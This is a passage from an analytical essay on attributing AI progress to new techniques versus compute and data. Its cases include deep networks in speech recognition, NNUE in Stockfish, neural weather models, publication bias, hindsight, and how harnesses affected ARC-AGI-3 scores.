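| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | | 16.0 (far more) |
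| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | |

Microsoft's result on Switchboard, a public test based on telephone conversations, is the best case of one group changing little except the technique. Microsoft kept the same recordings and language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, and the error rate fell by almost nine percentage points.

More data also helped the older method, which reached 18.6% with 2,000 hours of audio, about the same as the network with 309 hours. So the network helped at least as much as a 6.5-fold increase in data on this task. It probably helped more, because the 2,000-hour result also relied on combining several systems and adjusting them to each speaker, and the network's result used neither technique.

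Microsoft's intermediate results on the first Switchboard test also help to explain the gain:

| System | Parameters | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, hearing more of the sound before and after | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurately timed training labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
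| The same, with most connections removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

The simplest neural network did worse than the older method. Making the network deeper then removed 6.1 points without adding any parameters, and the final network needed only about half as many parameters as the mixture model. So neither size nor the mere switch to neural networks explains the gain well.

The compute was not equal, however. Graphics processors made the networks 10 to 100 times faster to train, and the experiments might not have been practical without them. But the older method could already spread its training across large clusters of ordinary machines, which Hinton and colleagues say was much harder with deep networks. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to have held the older method back.

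Unequal tuning doesn't seem to favour the networks either. Hinton and colleagues call the older systems "highly tuned". They were advocates of the new method, but they were comparing it with systems that their own companies had spent years improving. Microsoft also reused its Bing training recipe on Switchboard without changing it.

Deep networks reduced the error for all three companies, by about a third on Switchboard, 16% on Bing, 9% on YouTube and 7% on broadcast news. IBM may have gained only 1.3 points on broadcast news partly because its older system already adjusted to individual speakers, which Microsoft's 309-hour baseline did not. IBM also used a network to prepare inputs for the older method, and this gained 1.3 points with 50 hours of audio but only 0.5 with 430 hours.

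Google's voice input result needs a correction in the other direction. To train a network, researchers had to mark which sound occurs at each moment of a recording, which they did with an older recogniser. Google's recogniser had been trained on far more than the 5,870 hours in the table, so the network benefited indirectly from data it was not trained on.

These groups were not independent. Their networks descended from ones that had worked on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, and the groups may have acquired know-how along with the designs. This doesn't matter much for judging whether the technique works, since all three companies still had their old systems to compare it with, but it matters more for judging how easily a group with no such contacts could have adopted it.

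Results on TIMIT alone would have been weak evidence for the deep network. The network beat the best published results there, but at about the same time another team achieved a similar improvement by applying established techniques from large-vocabulary recognition. Difference-in-differences would have estimated the network's effect at roughly zero. The network was clearly better only on the larger tasks.

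Comparing adopters also can't show which part of a package matters if they all adopt the same package. The early successes that revived interest in deep networks for speech used pretraining, in which a network first learns the patterns in unlabelled audio. Hinton and colleagues later concluded that most of the gain came from elsewhere. On Switchboard, pretraining made a difference of less than one point. The networks' main advantages were that they made good use of the surrounding sound and learned to distinguish several thousand finer categories of speech sound, defined partly by neighbouring sounds. The older recognisers already used those categories, so part of the success came from combining the new technique with speech researchers' own work.

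### A shogi network in Stockfish

The case of Stockfish, a free chess program built by volunteers, comes even closer to changing one thing at a time. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, it calculated these scores using rules that experts had written by hand and tuned through many test games.

The replacement was NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Most moves change the information for only one or two squares, so the network recalculates the affected part and reuses the rest. This makes it fast enough to run on ordinary processors without a GPU. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added it to the program on 6 August 2020.

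In a test, Stockfish played against itself, with the network on one side and the handwritten rules on the other. Both sides had the same time on the same kind of processor. In 60,000 quick games on a single processor thread, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a rating gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 points. With eight threads and twice as much time, it gained 89.5 points over 40,000 games.

Stockfish with the network achieved this while examining far fewer positions. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, puts its speed at about half that of the old version. Lichess, a chess website that runs Stockfish on volunteers' computers, found that the new version could examine 2.25 million positions in the time the old one needed for 4 million. Both versions had equal time in the test, so the 90-point gain already accounts for this slowdown.

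Unlike AlphaGo's networks, NNUE ran on the same hardware as the older method, and the search stayed the same. Years of tuning had also made the baseline strong. It is hard to see what else but the network could have produced the 90 points in these games.

For comparison, Stockfish gained about 80 points a year over five years, according to the release notes for Stockfish 14. NNUE alone therefore brought more than a year's average progress. That average includes the gain from NNUE, so progress without it must have been slower.

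But the test equalises only the conditions during play. The network had already learned from millions of positions, each scored by a chess program searching to a moderate depth. That search and the training both used computing resources, and nobody has published a total. A full comparison would count those resources for the new method and the years of testing and tuning for the old one.

The test also doesn't account for the volunteers' effort. Stockfish's announcement credits 15 people with the change, including the three who wrote NNUE and first moved it to Stockfish, and two others supplied the first networks. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a burst of enthusiasm in the summer of 2020, when more people joined the testing and training. We don't know how much these people would have improved the handwritten rules if they had worked on those instead. At the usual pace, matching the network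 would have taken over a year, though a larger group might have been quicker.

The old rules remained useful for a while. On the day the developers added the network, they also changed the program to use it only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the faster rules otherwise, according to a change note copied to a chess forum. *Stockfish NNUE*, an article on the program's development, says this hybrid added 20 points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the complete new version was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor. The shogi network accounts for only about 90 of those points in the direct test, and some of the rest came from combining it with the rules it was supposed to replace.

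Later networks also trained on much more data. The developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated and billions from Leela Chess Zero, a separate project with its own neural network. An analyst who measured NNUE's contribution by comparing Stockfish 14 with the early 2020 version would also be counting the effect of Leela's computing.

### Weather models with different designs

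Weather forecasters traditionally use programs that solve physical equations for the atmosphere. The leading one is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2022 and 2023, several organisations produced neural networks that matched or beat such programs on standard measures of accuracy.

They used rather different designs. Some adapted vision transformers. Others used graph networks, which pass information between neighbouring points on a mesh around the globe. But almost all of them learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a 2016 version of its physics model. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, list the resources and results of several models:

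| Model | Design | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | Graph network | 1 GPU, 5.5 days | Similar to some physics models in daily use |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | Transformer | 192 GPUs, 16 days | Better than ECMWF's main physics forecast |
| GraphCast (DeepMind) | Graph network | 32 TPUs, 4 weeks | Better than that forecast on many measures |
| FuXi | Transformer | 8 GPUs, about 8 days | Similar to the average of ECMWF's 51 physics forecasts |

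The adopters differed so much in money and organisation that neither explains well what they had in common. Pangu-Weather used 48 times as many GPU-days as FuXi, though on older, slower chips. Keisler trained his model on a single GPU in less than a week.

The comparison with the physics forecast slightly favours the networks because they started from ERA5. For a forecast beginning at midnight, ERA5 uses observations from the following nine hours, while the real forecast can use only the first three hours of them. GraphCast's error rose by up to 5% when it started at times for which ERA5 also uses only three hours of later observations. Rasp and colleagues therefore include a fairer baseline, in which an older version of the physics model also starts from ERA5.

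Deep learning and ERA5 were not enough by themselves to match the physics models. Rasp and colleagues say that the studies from around 2020, which used coarse grids, did not come close. *ClimateLearn* (2023) tested three standard networks from computer vision and found that all three beat simple baselines, such as the average weather for the time of year, but did worse than the IFS. Something else must also have mattered, perhaps finer grids, more variables, better training or a more suitable design.

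### Holding the data and training fixed

Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues trained many network designs on the same data to find out how much the design matters (*Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics*, 2024). GraphCast had led earlier comparisons, but it also predicted 221 variables, against Pangu-Weather's 67, and used its own training procedure. The researchers gave every network the same eight variables and a similar training procedure, and varied its size from 50,000 to as many as 128 million parameters. They trained 179 versions three times each.

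No design was best in every comparison. ConvLSTM, which combines convolution with the LSTM, was the oldest design in the study. It was among the most accurate at three and five days ahead but fell behind at seven. Pangu-Weather did worse than the ordinary transformer on which Huawei had based it. GraphCast was the best of the small networks but improved less than others when made larger.

The ranking changed again when Karlbauer and colleagues ran the networks for a simulated year. ConvLSTM produced impossible weather, while GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a network built around the geometry of a sphere remained stable. Treating the Earth as round also helped in shorter forecasts, where three designs became more accurate on a mesh that avoids distortion near the poles, even though it had only 768 points instead of 2,048. The best design therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast looks.

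These results come from a grid with cells more than 600 kilometres wide at the equator, compared with about 28 kilometres for the leading models. Karlbauer and colleagues suggest that the features Huawei added to its transformer may be less necessary with only eight variables. They also did little to tune each network separately, so the shared procedure may have suited some networks better than others, as happened with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. For instance, the spherical network did worse than an older, related network in five-day forecasts, though its developers had reported the opposite.

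Experiments on larger models give some support to the idea that the design is not decisive. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) cites an ablation of Pangu-Weather in which a simpler network with better training had lower errors. It also describes an experiment on GraphCast that changed only the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual loss function penalises a forecast heavily for putting a storm in the wrong place, so a network learns to blur the details. With a different one, the smallest features that GraphCast could represent well shrank from 1,250 to 160 kilometres across.

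Garg and colleagues then compared the mistakes of ten models with different designs. All ten shared about half of the variation in their errors on the first day, and about 60% by the fifth. The researchers take this as evidence that a model's design matters less than its data and training.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The models started from the same description of the atmosphere, and small errors in it grow quickly because weather is chaotic, so even perfect models would share some mistakes. Garg and colleagues left physics models out of the comparison. If the IFS makes many of the same errors, a large part of the overlap comes from the difficulty of the problem, and we can learn little from it about ERA5 or neural networks.

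### What the shared data contributed

ECMWF's own learned model provides better evidence about data. The centre built the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) after seeing what outside models could do, so it too was copying. It began regular operation of a single-forecast version on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July. Both still run alongside the physics model, and version 2 of each went live on 12 May 2026. An established forecasting centre could therefore make the technique work too, at least after technology companies had demonstrated it.

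On the same day in May, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which supplies the starting conditions for both its own forecasts and the learned models. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a trial of the upgrade on two months of weather from early 2026. The IFS's physics-based forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet stayed about the same, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first version of AIFS got worse.

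The models that got worse had different designs, but all had received extra training on recent ECMWF data. That training made them more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the data. Pangu-Weather and Aurora both use transformers, yet only Aurora got worse. Training history therefore fits the pattern better than design does, although with so few models, another shared feature could be responsible.

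AIFS itself gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the upgrade raised the first version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. For version 2, the developers kept the core design of the single-forecast model but trained it partly on about five months of data from the upgraded system. Most of the added error disappeared, but in the Arctic, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still found temperature errors up to 30% larger than before the upgrade. They expect more data to help and plan to use it in version 3.

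These models depend heavily on ECMWF's data, but that doesn't show that the data caused the jump. Nearly all the successful models used ERA5, so comparing them can't measure its contribution. That would require similar networks trained on raw observations alone. ERA5 wasn't sufficient by itself, since the weaker networks of a few years earlier had learned from it too.

Deep learning and the data together deserve most of the credit for matching the physics models. No single design deserves much of it, because transformers and graph networks both succeeded, although some designs are clearly better for particular purposes. The physics models also deserve some credit. ECMWF's physics model filled the gaps between observations to create ERA5, the record these neural networks learned from, and it still helps produce the starting conditions for AIFS every day.

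## What cannot be established after the event

Every test described so far works on finished systems. Researchers can't go back to the months when the developers didn't yet know what would work, and some of the questions people most want answered are about those months.

### The search happened only once

Even released code doesn't record the experiments that led to the final design. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was trained on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. When ARC Prize reran the code with fewer, 300 copies did almost as well and 30 came within 4% of the best result. The code doesn't show whether the developers ever tried 300, which other designs they dropped, or how many people and chips they used along the way. We know about one abandoned version, which gave the model worked examples instead of a label, only because the developers mentioned it to ARC Prize in conversation.

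The compute used to find a technique can change the technique's value. Suppose an old method needs 500 GPU-days to reach some score and a new one needs 100, a compute-equivalent gain of 5. If the developers used 1,000 GPU-days on failed versions before they found the new method, it saves compute overall only from the third training run. Anyone deciding whether to fund a similar search needs to know about those 1,000 GPU-days, which can't be determined by rerunning the finished system.

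Discarded attempts also affect how far we should trust the successful one. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a team that independently tries 20 useless changes has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Other researchers can check for this by rerunning the successful version with new random seeds to see whether the improvement still appears.

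The search for the technique is harder to reconstruct. It helps if the developers are willing to give interviews or share old computing bills. It also helps if another group found the same method independently, as Cireşan's group did when it trained convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet. If two small teams found the method separately, the search probably didn't need enormous resources.

Sometimes even the finished system becomes unavailable. Brundage thought the best test of AlphaGo might be a match on equal hardware against Facebook's program darkfmcts3, but darkfmcts3 went offline after AlphaGo's win.

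### The failed imports nobody published

Image recognition, Go, speech and chess all saw a jump after somebody imported a technique. It's tempting to conclude that imports usually produce jumps, but these cases are famous because there was a jump. To get the chance that an import succeeds, we also need to count the imports that went nowhere:

chance of a jump after an import = jumps that followed an import ÷ imports tried

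The table gives two invented histories of the same field.

| | Imports tried | Jumps | Success rate | Other projects | Jumps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 40 | 20 | 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| History B | 400 | 20 | 5% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

In both histories, 20 of the 25 jumps (80%) followed an import. In history A, half of all imports produce a jump, and an import is 50 times as likely as another project to do so. In history B, one import in 20 produces a jump, and a project based on home-grown ideas is more likely to produce one.

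Journals and conferences mostly publish successes. Suppose researchers publish every import that works and only one in ten of those that fail. In history B, a reader would find 20 successes and 38 failures, and put the success rate at 34% when it's really 5%. Tan and colleagues' paper on language models in time-series forecasting is valuable partly because it reports an import that didn't help.

An analyst who doesn't know how many failures are missing from the record can still calculate how many would change the conclusion. With 20 successes and 38 failures on record, 142 unpublished failures would lower the success rate to 10%. That number is easier to judge than the rate, because people who know a field have some idea of how many groups work in it and how many projects each could have tried.

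Contests leave a better record of attempts because the organisers count everyone who enters. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC Prize's puzzles, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition and submitted 90 papers. Even if every paper came from a different team, 94% of the teams submitted none. But counting failed imports would also require finding out which technique each team used and where it came from.

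The number of failed imports also depends on when they are counted. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten rules. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years. Deep learning first did well in 2024, when systems that trained further on each puzzle during the test reached 53.5%. A count made in 2023 might have listed deep learning as a failed import, just as a count of speech recognisers in 1995 would have listed neural networks. Recording how much compute each failed attempt had might show which ones to try again.

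### Hindsight and interest

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His subjects read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group. These groups tended to give that outcome a higher probability than subjects who were told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

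Memory has a similar bias. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When asked later to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. An expert who says after a jump that the technique was bound to work, or that anyone with enough chips could have done it, may be making the same mistake in good faith.

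The forecasts about Go show how much people can disagree afterwards about what experts had expected. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had expected to wait another decade or more. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had said something like this in *Wired*. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and he found people who had been much less pessimistic. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

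Brundage also cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage counts that prediction as one year off. It is the best of the evidence because it dates from 2011, but it was probably a little lucky. Progress slowed afterwards, and Brundage thinks anyone who had redone the calculation in 2015 would have adjusted the forecast.

People can therefore choose which forecast to quote, and they often have a stake in the answer. The developer benefits if the win seems unexpected, because that makes it more impressive, and also has reason to credit the method over the hardware. Rivals would rather attribute the win to the size of the developer's cluster, because then it doesn't show that their own ideas were worse. An incumbent who has just lost can take comfort in believing that nobody could have predicted the result, or that the winner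 relied on the incumbent's earlier work.

People can report even simple facts differently. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that Facebook's program had lost to Zen. Facebook's researchers wrote in a footnote that they would have won a tournament game against a version of Zen but for a glitch.

People with an interest in a question can still be right about it, but their statements deserve extra weight when they go against that interest. AlQuraishi's verdict that DeepMind's computers mattered less than he had expected is such a statement, because as an academic he had good reason to blame them for the academics' defeat. His changing estimates of the academics' delay are less reliable.

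### Closed systems and ARC-AGI-3

Researchers could test HRM's parts separately because they had its code. The developers of the strongest commercial models usually don't release the weights (the values a network has learned), the training data or the training code. Outsiders can only send these models questions through an API, an interface for other programs. They can measure a jump in performance this way, but they can't retrain the model with the technique removed to test whether it caused the jump.

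A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model earns points for finishing levels in few moves:

level score = (human baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% on that level, and a model that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the reward for beating the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the benchmark's release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on 55 unpublished games.

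On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these hidden games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and shortens long conversations (compaction).

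| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model is the same in both columns, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harness. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the famous 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. The harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. More run-time compute probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort it cost $17,332, against $26,098 for the Standard run.

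Since the Provider Adapter changes two things at once, we don't know how much of the gap comes from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) doesn't separate them either. In OpenAI's July test on the 25 public games, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% with both features on.

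OpenAI also says that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. The Standard harness therefore removes something the network has learned to rely on, which is the problem with ablations that remove a part after training. A version of Astra trained with only its own notes might have scored more than 62.7% on the Standard harness. The gap measures how much this model depends on the features, and may overstate how much any model needs them.

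TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a different comparison spread. Many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. That mixes the effect of a new model with the effect of a new harness. The scores at maximum effort show what's missing:

| | Standard harness | With both memory features |
|---|---|---|
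| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If the two features multiplied Sol's score on the hidden games by as much as they did on the public ones, Sol's missing score with the features would be about 22%. The features would then add 15 points to Sol and 36 to Astra, and switching from Sol to Astra would add 55 points on the harness without the features and 76 on the harness with them. This is only a guess, since the public games are easier. But if it's roughly right, about 21 points come from the interaction between the model and the harness and can't be credited to either alone.

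### The rise from 0.5%

The Provider Adapter can't explain the rise to 62.7%, because ARC Prize also used a minimal set-up in March. OpenAI's own models improved greatly without it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in March, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Sol then scored 7.8%, and Astra scored 62.7%. Anthropic's results also jumped. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July.

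So something about the models changed, but outsiders can't tell what. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, which doesn't show whether a new technique, a larger training run or better data contributed most. In ARC Prize's recordings, Astra kept unusually precise notes in a compact shorthand it made up for each game, which must be useful on a harness where notes are all a model can keep. This is a clue to what changed, but it doesn't show which part of Astra's training taught it to do that.

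The low score in March is also hard to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying three other games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Some of the ability was apparently present in March, but the minimal set-up didn't reveal it.

Another possibility is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this already happened with the foundation's earlier benchmarks, perhaps by accident. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the benchmark's private numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training less useful but probably not useless.

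One partial remedy is to try the model on a test its developers have never seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, and found that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

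Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. His point about the single game is fair. The smaller gain across Witness as a whole is better evidence that part of the rise is specific to ARC-AGI-3, though it doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained for the benchmark.

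Companies' interests also affect these explanations. OpenAI blamed Sol's low score on the test settings and recommended its own API, though it had a good case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost. He also saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

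NVIDIA built an agent system around Opus 5 and credits the system's design with raising the score from 30% to 100%. The two scores are weak evidence for this, because the 30% comes from the hidden games and the 100% from the public ones. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Developers can give trusted outsiders more access than ordinary customers have. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, answers to a questionnaire and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). This access is enough to study the model's behaviour in much more detail, but METR would need the training code, the data and a great deal of compute to retrain the model without one technique. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

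### Records that would help next time

Some of these questions could be answered if people had kept records earlier, and forecasts are the easiest records to keep. Brundage wanted regular forecasts adjusted for effort, data and hardware. A useful forecast would specify all three, along with the method. Suppose one forecaster thinks compute drives progress and another credits a new technique. Both may predict a high score for a team that has the compute and the technique, so that team's success won't show which forecaster is right. If they also predict the score of a team with the compute and the old method, the next such team's result will prove one of them wrong. But nobody can score a forecast about a combination that never occurs.

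A forecast also has to be specific. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up behind companies' APIs. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first used to prompt GPT-3 and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. The prediction looks sensible after September, but it has no date or numbers, so it would be hard to prove wrong. ARC Prize also says that before the launch it expected models to keep needing more moves than people. Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Hindsight bias makes people remember being right, so it is unlikely to explain why ARC Prize remembers expecting the opposite.

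Teams could preserve more of the search by logging every experiment, including the ones they abandon. Each entry would record what the team changed and why, the compute and working hours it used, and the result. The team should start each entry before it knows the result, or people will leave out the failures. Companies won't want to publish such a log while it's commercially valuable, but they could deposit a sealed copy with an outside body and open it a few years later.

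Evaluators also need to keep dated copies of published results. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. A draft for journalists had given the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run in ARC Prize's table. The public headline score of 99.9% matches the best result across the six effort settings.

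Released code and weights let researchers run tests that nobody thought of at the time. Weights alone are enough to try another harness or give a model further training, as Shao and colleagues did with Qwen. Retraining a model without the technique requires the training code and data, and few outsiders could afford the compute for the largest models. Training a family of small models with and without the technique would be a cheaper substitute, but gains that grow with scale would be hard to judge from small models.

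Developers can also keep their old models available. ARC Prize now plans to report both harnesses on its leaderboard. If it runs GPT-5.6 Sol on the hidden games with the Provider Adapter, the result will fill in the unknown score in the table above.
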